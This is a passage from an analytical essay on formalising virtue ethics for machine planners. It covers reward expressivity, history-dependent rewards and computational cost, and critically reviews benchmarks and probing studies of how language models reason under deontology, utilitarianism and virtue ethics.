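because both sides contain the same four scores. The left side adds up the two generous plans and the right side adds up the other two. If each generous plan scored higher than each of the others, the left side would have to be larger, which is impossible.

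Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. One of their examples is a task in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states, which has the same structure as the generosity case. Another is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. This resembles even-handedness, since a teacher may mark strictly or leniently as long as she marks everyone alike.

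Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments in each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits them all. This is a particular problem for virtue, because a virtue is supposed to last when the surroundings change.

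The planner can discard the right answer before it compares whole policies, because it works backwards from the end and drops inferior continuations at each state and time. If the state records only the date, the planner scores a second gift of £10 as hitting the target and a second gift of £0 as missing it by 10. It therefore discards giving nothing, unless another consideration, such as cost, favours it.

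This does no harm if generosity is all that matters, because the planner can still recommend giving £0 and then £10. But if she has promised to give £10 on the first occasion, the planner has to choose between breaking the promise and giving £20. Giving £10 and then nothing would have kept the promise and been generous, but the planner ruled out giving nothing on the second occasion before it considered the first.

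The relevant history can be past conduct or a promise as well as a sum of money. Bench-Capon (2020), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, models the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which an agent who played all summer asks a worker for food in winter and will die without it. If only the present counts, the worker should show altruism and share. If the other agent was simply idle, Bench-Capon thinks justice may favour refusing, though he also allows for tolerance of a first offence. If the two had agreed to take turns at working, refusing would break a promise. The hungry agent and the food are the same in each version, so a planner with no record of the summer cannot tell the versions apart.

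Designers who compare options by counting virtues can violate the transitivity requirement. Suppose three options rank A, B, C by honesty, B, C, A by kindness, and C, A, B by courage. A beats B on two of the three virtues, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A planner that discarded every option beaten by another would discard all three. Someone who judges virtue overall, as Swanton does, need not count virtues this way, but she has to provide the overall ranking herself.

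### Adding motive and history to the state

A designer can solve the generosity problem by recording the first gift as part of the state. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes the general method. The designer writes the relevant conditions on the past in a formal logic, then extends the state so that a reward that ignores the past favours the same behaviour on the new states as the history-dependent reward did on the old ones. Standard planning methods mostly rely on rewards that ignore the past, so they can be used with the extended state.

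For generosity, the method has to track little extra information. With 20 occasions to give £0 or £10, there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible running totals. The method is therefore practical if a short summary of the past is enough. Without such a summary, designers have to use the general model in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), where both the reward and the choice of action can depend on the entire sequence of states so far.

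For many virtues, nobody knows in advance what the summary should contain. Gratitude depends on who helped whom and what the helper gave up, and forgiveness may depend on whether someone has apologised. If McDowell is right that no code captures what a virtuous person knows, no fixed list of past facts will be enough for every case. Bench-Capon partly avoids this by letting other agents contribute facts as arguments during a decision, so that the hungry agent can mention the agreement to take turns. But this also lets an agent falsely claim that there was an agreement.

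Motive is harder to add than history. If the designer records contempt as a fact about Hal at the start, the contempt is there whether he takes the insulin or waits, so it may count equally against both. If the designer instead creates two actions, "take with care" and "take with contempt", the planner will always choose the first when nothing else differs, which is good advice only if Hal can choose to start caring about Carla.

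The planner may also have to infer Hal's motive from what he does. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which some facts are hidden. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024) lists known results on how hard such problems are. With a finite horizon, they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves them all quickly. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve all of them.

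### Judging whole policies or leaving gaps in the ranking

The arguments in the 2025 procedure already compare whole policies, so a designer could stop the planner from discarding continuations and choose between policies using the arguments alone. This approach fits the view in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that a virtue is a disposition of the whole policy. It can also represent some things that a reward cannot. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward can make a random policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, the only best one. That helps explain why Vishwanath and colleagues added a penalty that depends on the policy.

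However, there are far too many policies to compare. Having only two actions in each of the Lost Insulin experiment's 286 combinations of state and time would give about 10⁸⁶ policies. In the runs without a budget, discarding inferior continuations reduced the number to eight. Kolker and colleagues already recommend their planner only for small problems, and suggest sampling histories or looking only a few steps ahead. When assessing virtue, looking only a few steps ahead may miss a later occasion when someone repays a kindness.

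A designer can instead accept an incomplete ranking. The planner would treat giving £0 and giving £10 on the second occasion as incomparable until the first gift was known, so it would keep both and find the plan that also fulfils the promise. In the worst case, the number of continuations doubles with every occasion, unless the planner can merge those with the same total.

Other theories can also leave some actions unranked. Bench-Capon describes a form of utilitarianism by John Horty in which an action is right unless some alternative does at least as well in every possible circumstance and better in some. But any pairs of actions that a theory still cannot rank at the end reduce its influence. If a virtue ethicist cannot rank a kind lie against a harsh truth, neither attacks the other on her behalf, and the outcome depends on the theories that can rank them. She may accept this when both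 acts are decent, but she is less likely to when both are terrible, because the procedure treats her inability to rank them as having no objection to either.

### How much of the cost is peculiar to virtue

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* shows that the other theories also require a lot of computation. Stenseke calls a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A consequentialist who wants the best set of actions from n candidates may have to examine 2ⁿ sets, or n! sequences if the order matters, both of which grow faster than that. For 20 actions, that is about a million sets or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. Deontologists face comparable difficulties when they derive obligations in rich logics or work out how others will respond to a rule. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible under all three families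 of theory.

Stenseke examines only one necessary part of virtue ethics, learning from experience. Aristotle emphasised this part when he said that the young lack practical wisdom because it concerns particulars. A virtue learned in advance may take little computation to apply when a familiar situation recurs, because most of the computation was done in training.

One standard formula gives the number of labelled examples that is enough for a learner to choose reliably from a finite set of possible rules, provided that the set contains the correct rule:

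n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of possible rules, ε is the error the designers will accept and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Suppose the learner must recognise courageous acts from ten yes-or-no facts, with ε and δ both 0.05. If courage is a simple checklist, in which each fact is required, forbidden or irrelevant, there are 3¹⁰ possible rules and 280 examples are enough. If any combination of facts could matter, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and the formula gives about 14,300 examples. With 20 facts, it gives about 14.5 million.

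The learner therefore does well if virtue is simple, but McDowell's argument gives designers a reason to doubt that it is. Stenseke similarly argues that the main difficulty is justifying the assumptions that make learning possible, rather than the amount of computation. For example, a designer who assumes that courage can be reduced to a checklist has answered a moral question before the learner sees any examples.

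These formulas and worst-case results are a poor guide to what machines can do in practice. Stenseke acknowledges that learning systems often succeed where theory cannot explain why. The results are better evidence that machines cannot be guaranteed to be virtuous than that they cannot usefully approximate virtue. Stenseke also proposes that a theory meant to guide action should require only computations the agent can manage. A virtue ethicist who offers a criterion of rightness rather than a decision procedure can reject that requirement, but she then has to say what the planner should compute instead.

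### Whether virtue should vote at all

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes virtue ethics as mainly about whether a person deserves praise and lives a life worth living. On that view, virtue fits the procedure badly because a vote on what Hal should do addresses a different question. The survey also warns against picking convenient features from a theory without considering how they fit into an agent's wider reasoning. The likeness score above is open to this criticism because it includes what exemplars would do but not why.

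Alternatively, virtue could shape how a machine learns. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) translates virtue into starting tendencies that steer learning towards stable, beneficial traits. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* sketches a system that first rules out forbidden actions, then uses a "context router" to choose between a virtue policy and a utilitarian one. The router would learn when to switch by interacting with other agents. Nobody has tested this design. The router also needs a standard for deciding which theory suits a situation. If that standard is long-term social cooperation, as the paper suggests, the choice between virtue and utility depends on an outcome. The paper raises the question of whether all such guidance must eventually be reduced to a single reward.

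Another option is to use virtue to set the weights, in which case virtue ethics would need no critical questions of its own. Bench-Capon takes his ordering from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five levels of need, which run from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. A selfish agent puts its own higher-level needs above someone else's more basic ones, and an altruistic agent does the reverse. In Kolker and colleagues' planner, such preferences would determine how Hal's welfare ranks against Carla's. That ranking already determined whether Hal stole or waited in their experiment.

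This is easy to implement and explain, but it is a coarse account of Hal's case. His life and Carla's are needs at the same level, where Bench-Capon considers it normal to put oneself first, so taking the insulin is not selfish. This holds even if Hal is only in slight danger and Carla is almost certain to die, because the levels don't include probabilities. Elsewhere Bench-Capon says that people may risk their own welfare but not other people's, which would count against Hal. Fixed weights don't solve the generosity problem either, because the weight on giving has to fall after the first gift.

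McDowell's account suggests a third role, in which virtue determines which facts the machine considers. Suppose whoever describes the case overlooks that Carla will need her insulin. The expected utility of taking it rises from −5 to −2.5, because only Hal's death counts, and taking it is also less objectionable on the target account. The theories agree more strongly, but only because they all leave out the same fact. A considerate person would have thought of Carla when describing the case, and a vote for virtue at the end cannot correct the omission.

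The drawback is that an error in perception affects every theory at once, so the designers lose the independent check they wanted from using several. Stakeholders who are unsure about virtue ethics also cannot give it a credence of 0.3, since there is no obvious way to describe a case with 30% of a virtuous person's attention. Noticing Carla's need doesn't commit anyone to virtue ethics, because a careful utilitarian has to notice it too. A machine could perceive everything a virtuous person would and still choose by total welfare alone. A virtue ethicist who objects to some of those choices still needs a way to rule them out, even if she leaves the ranking of the rest to other theories.

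## Testing language models under several moral theories

Before a planner can use virtue ethics, someone has to specify how each option rates under the theory. Dubey and colleagues used a language model for this, but did not have ethicists check its answers. Other researchers have tested language models on such questions, and their tests measure three different properties.

Suppose a tester asks a model whether Hal may take Carla's insulin. If she tells the model to answer as a Kantian and checks its reasoning against Kant, she measures theory fidelity. If she names no theory and checks which theory the answer fits best, she measures the model's preference among theories. If she stays within one theory, words the question several ways and looks for contradictions, she measures consistency. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that gives utilitarian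 answers whatever theory she names has a clear preference and may be consistent, but has no fidelity to Kant.

### What the ETHICS dataset asked

Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020, and researchers still use it. It has separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In the virtue part, a model has to tell which trait word fits the person in a short scene. In an invented example in the same style, Carla finds Hal collapsed at her door and gives him half her insulin, and the model should choose "generous" over "cowardly" to describe her.

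*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) objects that these questions do not measure whether a model follows the theories they are named after. The deontology questions test whether the model understands moral rules, the utilitarian ones whether it knows how pleasant different situations are, and the virtue ones whether it can identify character traits. A model could have all three abilities whichever theory it followed. A rule utilitarian also relies on rules, and a utilitarian can recognise cowardice as well as a follower of Aristotle can. Virtue ethics differs from its rivals in treating virtue as the foundation of other moral notions. To test for this, a question would have to ask whether Carla's gift was right because of her generosity or because it saved a life.

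The objection is sound, but the virtue questions still have some use. Hursthouse's rules help only someone who can apply words such as "uncharitable", and ETHICS tests a simple version of that ability. A high score shows that a model has some of the vocabulary a virtue ethicist needs.

The virtue checklist that Choi and colleagues gave their philosophy specialists is closer to virtue ethics. One criterion is whether a response avoids both an extreme and a "mechanical midpoint", and shows the degree appropriate to the situation. Another is whether it came from careful attention to the particular case instead of a general rule. These criteria correspond to Aristotle's ideas of the mean and practical wisdom. But the scorer must decide what degree is appropriate, so the result depends on the scorer's own practical wisdom.

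### Reasoning within an assigned theory

MoReBench-Theory, a 150-scenario part of *MoReBench*, is the most direct test of fidelity. Each model received the name of a theory, a one-paragraph definition of it and a scenario, and had to give its reasoning and a decision. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote the scoring rubrics, in which each criterion concerns one point about one scenario and has a weight from −3 to +3. In one scenario from the main benchmark, a climbing team's strongest member shows signs of altitude sickness. A response earns credit for noticing that this could mean danger for the others and loses credit for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind.

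A response earns a criterion's weight, ignoring its sign, by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns. Suppose a rubric has three criteria weighted +3, +2 and −3. A response that meets only the first gets (3 + 3)/8, or 75 out of 100. A blank response would get 3/8, because it avoids the negative criterion. In the main benchmark, negative criteria make up about a tenth of the weight, so a blank response would score about 10.

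GPT-oss-120b, one of the 14 language models under test, also did the marking. On a sample from the main benchmark, its marks matched a human expert's about as well as a second expert's did (77.2 against 74.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

The table gives the average scores for the reasoning traces, which are the text a model produces before it answers, and for the final answers.

| Theory | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
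|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism (rules that self-interested bargainers would accept) | 56.7 | 68.8 |

*MoReBench* suggests that models do best on Kant's and Bentham's theories because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how developers train models on human preferences. Both explanations assume that the gap comes from the models. But the researchers drew ten scenarios from each of three sources for each of the five theories, which implies that each theory had its own 30 scenarios. If so, virtue reasoning may have scored lower because its scenarios were harder or its rubrics stricter.

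All 14 models scored lower on virtue than on Kant, both in their traces and in their final answers. Harder virtue scenarios would produce the same pattern, since every model faced them. The researchers also ran a statistical test that adjusted for differences between models, and the gap between Kantian and virtue reasoning was highly significant. But the test appears to have used a single average for each model and theory, so it could not adjust for differences between scenarios.

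The models also differ less in virtue scores than the trace results suggest. Scores on traces range from 27.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7 for the smaller of two Qwen3 models, but scores on final answers range only from 63.6 to 78.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.6 for virtue on its final answers, and its traces scored badly under every theory, with 44.6 at best. For closed models, testers mostly see a generated summary of the trace, which may omit points that the rubric rewards.

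Summaries do not explain the average gap, however, because removing the three Gemini models only reduces the difference between Kantian and virtue traces from 7.9 points to 6.9. The difference on final answers is 3.9 points, but scoring final answers favors longer ones, which have more chances to meet a criterion. The two Claude models wrote the shortest final answers, less than half the average length, and had the two lowest scores under all five theories.

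One experiment on the main benchmark gives some reason to pay attention to traces, because it shows that their content can determine a model's decision. The researchers replaced the traces of three models with arguments written by human experts. The models switched from their original choice in 81% to 92% of cases when the new argument opposed it, compared with 1% to 10% when the argument supported it. However, the models followed the argument readily whichever side it took, which is less reassuring.

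Another difficulty is that the definition of virtue ethics contains two standards, the agent's character and what a truly virtuous person would do, which conflict in the case of the callous Hal. Two models could follow the definition faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on him, and their scores would then depend on which standard the rubric's writer had in mind.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems reason as virtue ethicists. The comparison between theories is confounded and would need a new design whichever models were tested.

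### Which theory a model favours

*TriEthix* tests which moral theory a model prefers by giving it 30 realistic dilemmas and requiring it to pick, for each one, an option that represents virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism. The choices produce a profile with a score for each theory. The tester then puts moral pressure on the model to change its choice, records how often it does so, and asks for a justification. Profiles and how often models changed their choices differed between model families and within them, depending on a model's size, its generation and whether it was a reasoning model.

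A forced choice produces a clear profile, but it treats the theories as competitors even in easy cases, where they agree and a model may accept all three reasons for the same act. Choosing the "virtue" option also does not show that the model chose it for the sake of virtue. The flip rate is hard to interpret because a model that never changes its answer may be following a principle or failing to respond to good reasons for changing it.

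*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a method without this restriction, in which a model can agree with statements from several moral theories. The researchers showed fine-tuned models statements typical of deontologists, utilitarians, virtue ethicists and people who defer to authority, and recorded how often each model agreed. They counted explicit disagreement separately, because a model that hedges has a low rate of agreement without rejecting anything. However, a model that agrees with a general statement about character may not judge a particular case by it.

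*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) presents VirtueMap, a finer-grained test of which virtues a model's choices express. The questionnaire has seven everyday dilemmas, each with five possible responses that the model ranks from most to least ethically preferable. In one dilemma, a colleague has made a spreadsheet error in a report that management has already praised, and the responses range from reporting the mistake immediately to leaving the report unchanged.

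The scoring depends on five reference orderings for each dilemma, one per virtue, which rank the responses by how strongly they express that virtue. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos proposed the orderings themselves, then showed each one to more than 100 people online, with the dilemma and a definition of the virtue. Respondents could confirm or correct the ordering, and the researchers kept it only if at least 95% confirmed it.

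The test is lenient despite its strict threshold, because people tend to accept a plausible ranking when they are shown one. Five responses can be ranked in 120 ways, and it's hard to believe that 95% of people would have chosen the same ranking unprompted. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and recommend a comparison with people who rank the responses without seeing a proposed ranking.

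To score a ranking, they give the five places 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, in both the model's ranking and the reference ordering. For each response they multiply the two numbers, then add up the products:

A = Σ (points in the model's ranking × points in the reference ordering).

A is 55 if the two orders are identical and 35 if one is the reverse of the other. The final score is

S = 100 × (A − 35) / 20.

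Swapping the top two responses gives A = 54 and a score of 95. A random ranking scores 50 on average.

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos tested nine model families and collected 44 complete runs, between three and six for each.

| Virtue | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom | 90.4 | 87.4 (Llama) | 93.4 (Qwen) |
| Truthfulness | 82.3 | 78.8 (DeepSeek) | 86.0 (Claude) |
| Justice | 80.5 | 74.1 (DeepSeek) | 83.8 (MiniMax) |
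| Courage | 78.0 | 72.1 (DeepSeek) | 83.1 (Claude) |
| Temperance | 76.9 | 72.0 (MiniMax) | 82.3 (GPT) |

Many of the differences between models are too small to mean much, because the margins of error range from ±3.6 to ±4.8 points. The differences in courage and temperance are larger, but these two scores are not independent. Each model gives one ranking per dilemma, and the researchers score it against all five reference orderings. Wherever the orderings for courage and temperance differ, no ranking can score 100 on both. Across the nine families, the two scores correlate at about −0.78, so a model that scores high on courage tends to score low on temperance.

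VirtueMap therefore measures priorities more than separate traits. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos likewise describe the profiles as patterns of response and warn against concluding that a model has virtues. McDowell would object to the coordinate system, since he thinks real courage never conflicts with real temperance. The profiles also don't show that a model favours virtue ethics over other theories. The model is asked only which response is ethically preferable, and a utilitarian might put honest disclosure first because hidden errors do harm.

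The researchers report a rank consistency of 90.3%, which means that two runs of the same model on the same dilemma put a given pair of responses in the same order about nine times out of ten. Chance would give 50%. They shuffled the order of the responses between runs but kept the wording of the dilemmas the same, so the figure doesn't show whether rewording a dilemma would change the ranking.

### Contradictions within one theory

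*Incoherent by Design?* tests what happens when the wording changes. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum wrote four scenarios. In the first, someone lies to a dying mother with dementia, who has forgotten that her husband is dead and keeps asking for him. In the others, a manager divides funds between busy and small libraries, a hospital director chooses between palliative care for ten dying children and a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year, and an employer decides whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.

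They wrote three prompts for each scenario and theory, each suggesting the theory without naming it. A deontological prompt about the mother, for example, mentions the universal duty to tell the truth. They gave all 36 prompts to three models. Gemini and human annotators helped them translate the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory and permissible. Finally, they compared each model's three answers for each scenario and theory in pairs, looking for contradictions. This makes 12 pairs per theory for each model, or 36 across the three models. The published fractions imply the following counts.

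| Theory | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

Two of the published averages do not match these cells. The paper reports 0.22 for utilitarianism and 0.1375 for virtue ethics, but the cells total 7 of 36 (0.19) and 3 of 36 (0.08). The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from 7 of the 9 pairs for deontology in the dementia scenario.

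The models appear most consistent as virtue ethicists, but the evidence is thin. Even if all the pairs were independent, a gap at least as large as that between 9 and 3 contradictions would arise by chance about one time in nine. The order also depends on one scenario, the dementia case. Without it, deontology has 2 contradictions in 27 pairs, virtue ethics 3 and utilitarianism 6.

Some of the contradictions in the table are also doubtful. In one answer about the mother, Llama wrote that whether lying is morally correct depends on the motivations and consequences. In the paired answer, it wrote that this depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on the long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean exactly the same thing, but most readers would see two vague statements of the same view.

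The count of contradictions for virtue ethics also conflicts with the paper's own worked example. Nokhiz and colleagues use two of Llama's answers about the employee to illustrate an inconsistency. In the first, dismissal may be the only correct option if the company values strict adherence to its policies, while in the second, the employer must explore alternatives before deciding. Yet their table records no contradictions for Llama in that scenario. If the example counts, virtue ethics has at least four contradictions.

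Both of those answers end with the statement that the decision depends on the circumstances and the company's values. Such noncommittal answers are hard to contradict, and a model that replied "it depends" to every prompt would get a perfect score. Prompts about virtue may produce such answers more often than prompts about rules. One prompt about the employee describes leniency as mercy and another describes dismissal as steadfastness, and a model can praise both qualities without choosing between them. To rule out high scores that come from noncommittal answers, a tester would have to record how often each theory's prompts produced a definite verdict.

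The study also measures consistency without first checking that the answers follow the theory being tested. One utilitarian prompt contains the argument that small rural libraries should get the money because it would do more good there. Llama's answer supported this conclusion, but mainly on grounds of equality and social justice. That answer was hardly utilitarian, so a contradiction between it and another answer is not a contradiction within utilitarianism. The three models are also small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. Larger ones might contradict themselves less, or might only be better at hedging.

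### Mixing theories in one argument

Models tend to use several moral theories when they aren't assigned one. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about everyday moral cases in four steps. For each step, a separate model divided 100 points among the five theories that *MoReBench* uses. The dominant theory, meaning the one with the most points, changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of the arguments kept the same one throughout.

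The dominant theory changes less often than it would by chance. If it were random at each step, it would change 80% of the time, and fewer than 1% of arguments would keep the same one throughout. The leading theory also typically gets only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis can count as a switch. In the third step, where the instruction was to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, all three models moved towards utilitarianism. Huang and colleagues suggest that this wording may have prompted the models to weigh benefits and drawbacks.

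It is unclear whether the switches are a fault. Human annotators found them logically justified in 94% of 90 judgements, but the automated scorer gave Llama's arguments an average of only 0.191 out of 1 for justified transitions. That average includes the 17.7% of arguments that had no switch and automatically received 1, so the arguments that did switch must have averaged less than 0.02. Because the automated scores disagree so much with the human judgements, they are poor evidence that the switches lack reasons.

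Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model is more accurate when it has to stick to one theory. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios under four conditions, with the following average accuracy.

| | Free to use any theory | One assigned theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Reasoning in steps improved the models' accuracy only when they could mix theories. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels in three datasets of everyday moral judgements, including ETHICS. A strict follower of Bentham or Kant should sometimes disagree with everyday judgements, so the models may have lost some accuracy because they applied a single theory faithfully. The result is therefore better evidence that common moral opinion does not follow any one theory than that using a single theory makes a model's moral reasoning worse.

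However, arguments that changed theories often were 1.29 times as susceptible to attempts at persuasion. This susceptibility could matter more than the accuracy figures for a machine that has to resist manipulation.

Another way to deal with mixed reasoning is to describe each case as a mixture from the start, as Aijaz and colleagues do with their three weights. They took the weights from a language model, DeepSeek V3, because its scores were the closest to those of human annotators, and treated its scores as the true values. The weights are therefore one model's estimates of which theories a case involves.

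The system was 88.89% accurate at picking one of 15 specific theories, five from each of the three families. This is harder than picking a family, since guessing would be right only about 7% of the time. The virtue family consists of Aristotelian, Stoic, Confucian and Thomistic ethics and the ethics of care. The cases came from online discussion forums, and DeepSeek wrote more where the researchers could not find enough.

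All the accuracies in the paper correspond to whole numbers out of 90, which suggests a test set of 90 cases. If so, the full system classified 80 correctly. Removing the weights for the three theories alone lowered this to 77, and removing facts about the context alone, such as the agent's intention and the severity of the outcome, lowered it to 73. Using only the text, the system classified 70 correctly.

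The system had the most trouble with Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic ethics and two forms of utilitarianism. It mostly confused theories in the same family, and it never confused divine command theory with any other.

### Looking inside the models

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) looked instead at the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from those numbers. They used six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained a separate probe for each of the five parts of ETHICS.

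In Llama 3.3 70B, the virtue probe was 95% accurate and the utilitarian probe 84%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes patterns of character more readily than judgements about outcomes. A simpler explanation is that the virtue questions in ETHICS are easier, since recognising that a trait word fits a scene takes less reasoning than comparing how pleasant two situations are.

Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other parts of the ETHICS dataset. If the model recorded only whether something was good or bad, a probe trained on one part should work about equally well on all of them. The deontology probe was right 67% of the time on virtue questions, but the commonsense probe was right only 51% of the time on justice questions, which is close to guessing. The probes also remained highly confident when they were wrong. They conclude that the model represents the theories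 separately, though with a lot of overlap. But the parts of the dataset also differ in format and wording, so a probe could fail on a new part just because it had learned the format of the part it was trained on.

The researchers also asked whether a model becomes less predictable when its deontological and utilitarian probes disagree. They measured the conflict between the two as

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u),

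where p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the two probes give and c is a probe's confidence, defined as 2 × |p − 0.5|. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, both probes are confident and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they are 0.9 and 0.45, the second probe is nearly undecided, so C is only 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. For each selected scenario, the researchers generated ten answers and measured how much the choices varied. Greater conflict went with more varied choices in all three models they report, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36.

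Xu and colleagues later published further checks alongside their original claims. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions often changed, because the probes had partly learned the wording of the ETHICS templates. They also pushed a model's internal numbers in the direction a probe had identified. This changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its moral judgements more accurate. They had not controlled for difficulty, and a hard scenario could make both the probes conflict and the model's answers vary.

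They maintain that the uneven transfer between theories is still a sound observation. It accurately describes how the probes performed, but after the rewording test it is weak evidence that a model has separate representations of deontology and virtue ethics rather than of two styles of question.

Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the mixture of moral theories in each step of an argument. The probes had 17% to 22% less error than a baseline that used only the step's position. But when the researchers tried to use such probes to keep a model to one theory, they estimated that they could reduce switching between theories by at most 7% to 9%. Similar interventions during generation strengthened the link between consistency and accuracy in Qwen but removed it in Llama, so a developer cannot assume that a method tested on one model will work on another.

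## What a fair comparison across theories would need

A language model may score lower on virtue ethics than on Kant because it is worse at virtue ethics, or because the scenarios were harder, the marking was stricter or the prompts invited vague answers. A fair comparison has to rule out the last three explanations. The Lost Insulin case illustrates four challenges that Dennis and colleagues identify in testing machine ethics.

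| Challenge | In the Lost Insulin case |
|---|---|
| What ability does the test measure? | Does the machine say whether taking the insulin is wrong, compare taking it with waiting, or choose? |
| How will people use the output? | Does the machine advise Hal, or would it unlock Carla's door itself? |
| Which moral features count? | Deaths, ownership, promises, Hal's reasons? |
| What counts as a correct answer? | Is waiting a mistake, or one of several acceptable answers? |

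Which ability is tested can favour one theory. A utilitarian can easily rank all the options, while a deontologist may be able to say only which ones are forbidden, so a test that requires a ranking puts the deontologist at a disadvantage. How the output will be used also matters, because the right act for a person may not be right for a machine in the same circumstances.

Dennis and colleagues ask that every test scenario, whether a prompt, a simulation or a set of sensor readings, be translatable into the moral features that different theories use: utilities, virtues, duties, causes and intentions. The original Lost Insulin case only partly meets this standard. It includes what a deontologist needs to begin, namely that the insulin belongs to Carla and that Hal may not enter her house. But it lacks the probabilities a utilitarian needs, which Kolker and colleagues had to add, and it includes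 nothing about Hal's motives or past conduct for a virtue ethicist to consider. If a model gives a thin answer as a virtue ethicist, the reason may be that it had less information to work with.

Supplying the missing facts creates another problem, because including a sentence about Hal's contempt for Carla draws the model's attention to it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for relying on ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features. According to MINT Lab's literature report *Language Model Moral Competence*, one of the paper's two experiments used standard scenarios, and language models generally did better on them than people without expertise in ethics. The other used new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words, and several models did significantly worse than people. Newer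 models may do better, but the reversal shows how much a result can depend on how the scenarios are written.

A tester can meet both requirements by including the facts each theory needs, mixing them with irrelevant ones, and conveying motives through Hal's words and actions. Dennis and colleagues also want scenarios to contain only what a system could realistically know when it starts to decide, and an adviser would rarely know Hal's motives any other way.

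### Whether anyone can benchmark ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no such test can measure how ethical a system is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, and it needs correct answers to compare a model's answers with.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs morally correct answers.
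3. Moral dilemmas cannot provide them, because philosophers design dilemmas to expose tensions between theories and intuitions, not to have a right answer.
4. Public opinion cannot provide them either. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Their answers show what people say they want, from which nothing follows about what a car ought to do.
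5. Morally correct answers exist only if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Philosophers dispute this, so researchers may not assume it.
6. Even if realism is true, no dataset can cover the endless variety of rare situations that a system may meet.
7. Therefore nobody can benchmark ethics.

They recommend asking how well a system matches particular values, and whose values those are.

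The third and fourth premises are good objections to many existing tests, although a tester can avoid the third by using clear cases, such as whether to evacuate a burning house. The fifth shows that researchers who call a model "ethical" are making an assumption they haven't defended. But a disputed assumption may still be true, so the claim that a benchmark is impossible depends on the sixth premise. That premise would also rule out driving tests, which can't cover every road but still help people learn who can drive. Rare situations limit how far a score generalises, but they do not make it meaningless.

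The argument also mostly doesn't apply to tests of theory fidelity. LaCroix and Luccioni discuss the objection that a vision system can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns although unicorns do not exist. They reply that this works because people agree on what counts as a unicorn, whereas without moral facts there is nothing for data on morality to be accurate about. People can likewise agree on what act utilitarianism implies for Hal whether or not it is true, so a tester can mark an answer as good or bad utilitarian reasoning without being a moral realist, but can't then call the model ethical. There is less agreement on what virtue ethics implies, since Hursthouse and Slote disagree about the callous Hal.

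### Scoring reasons as well as verdicts

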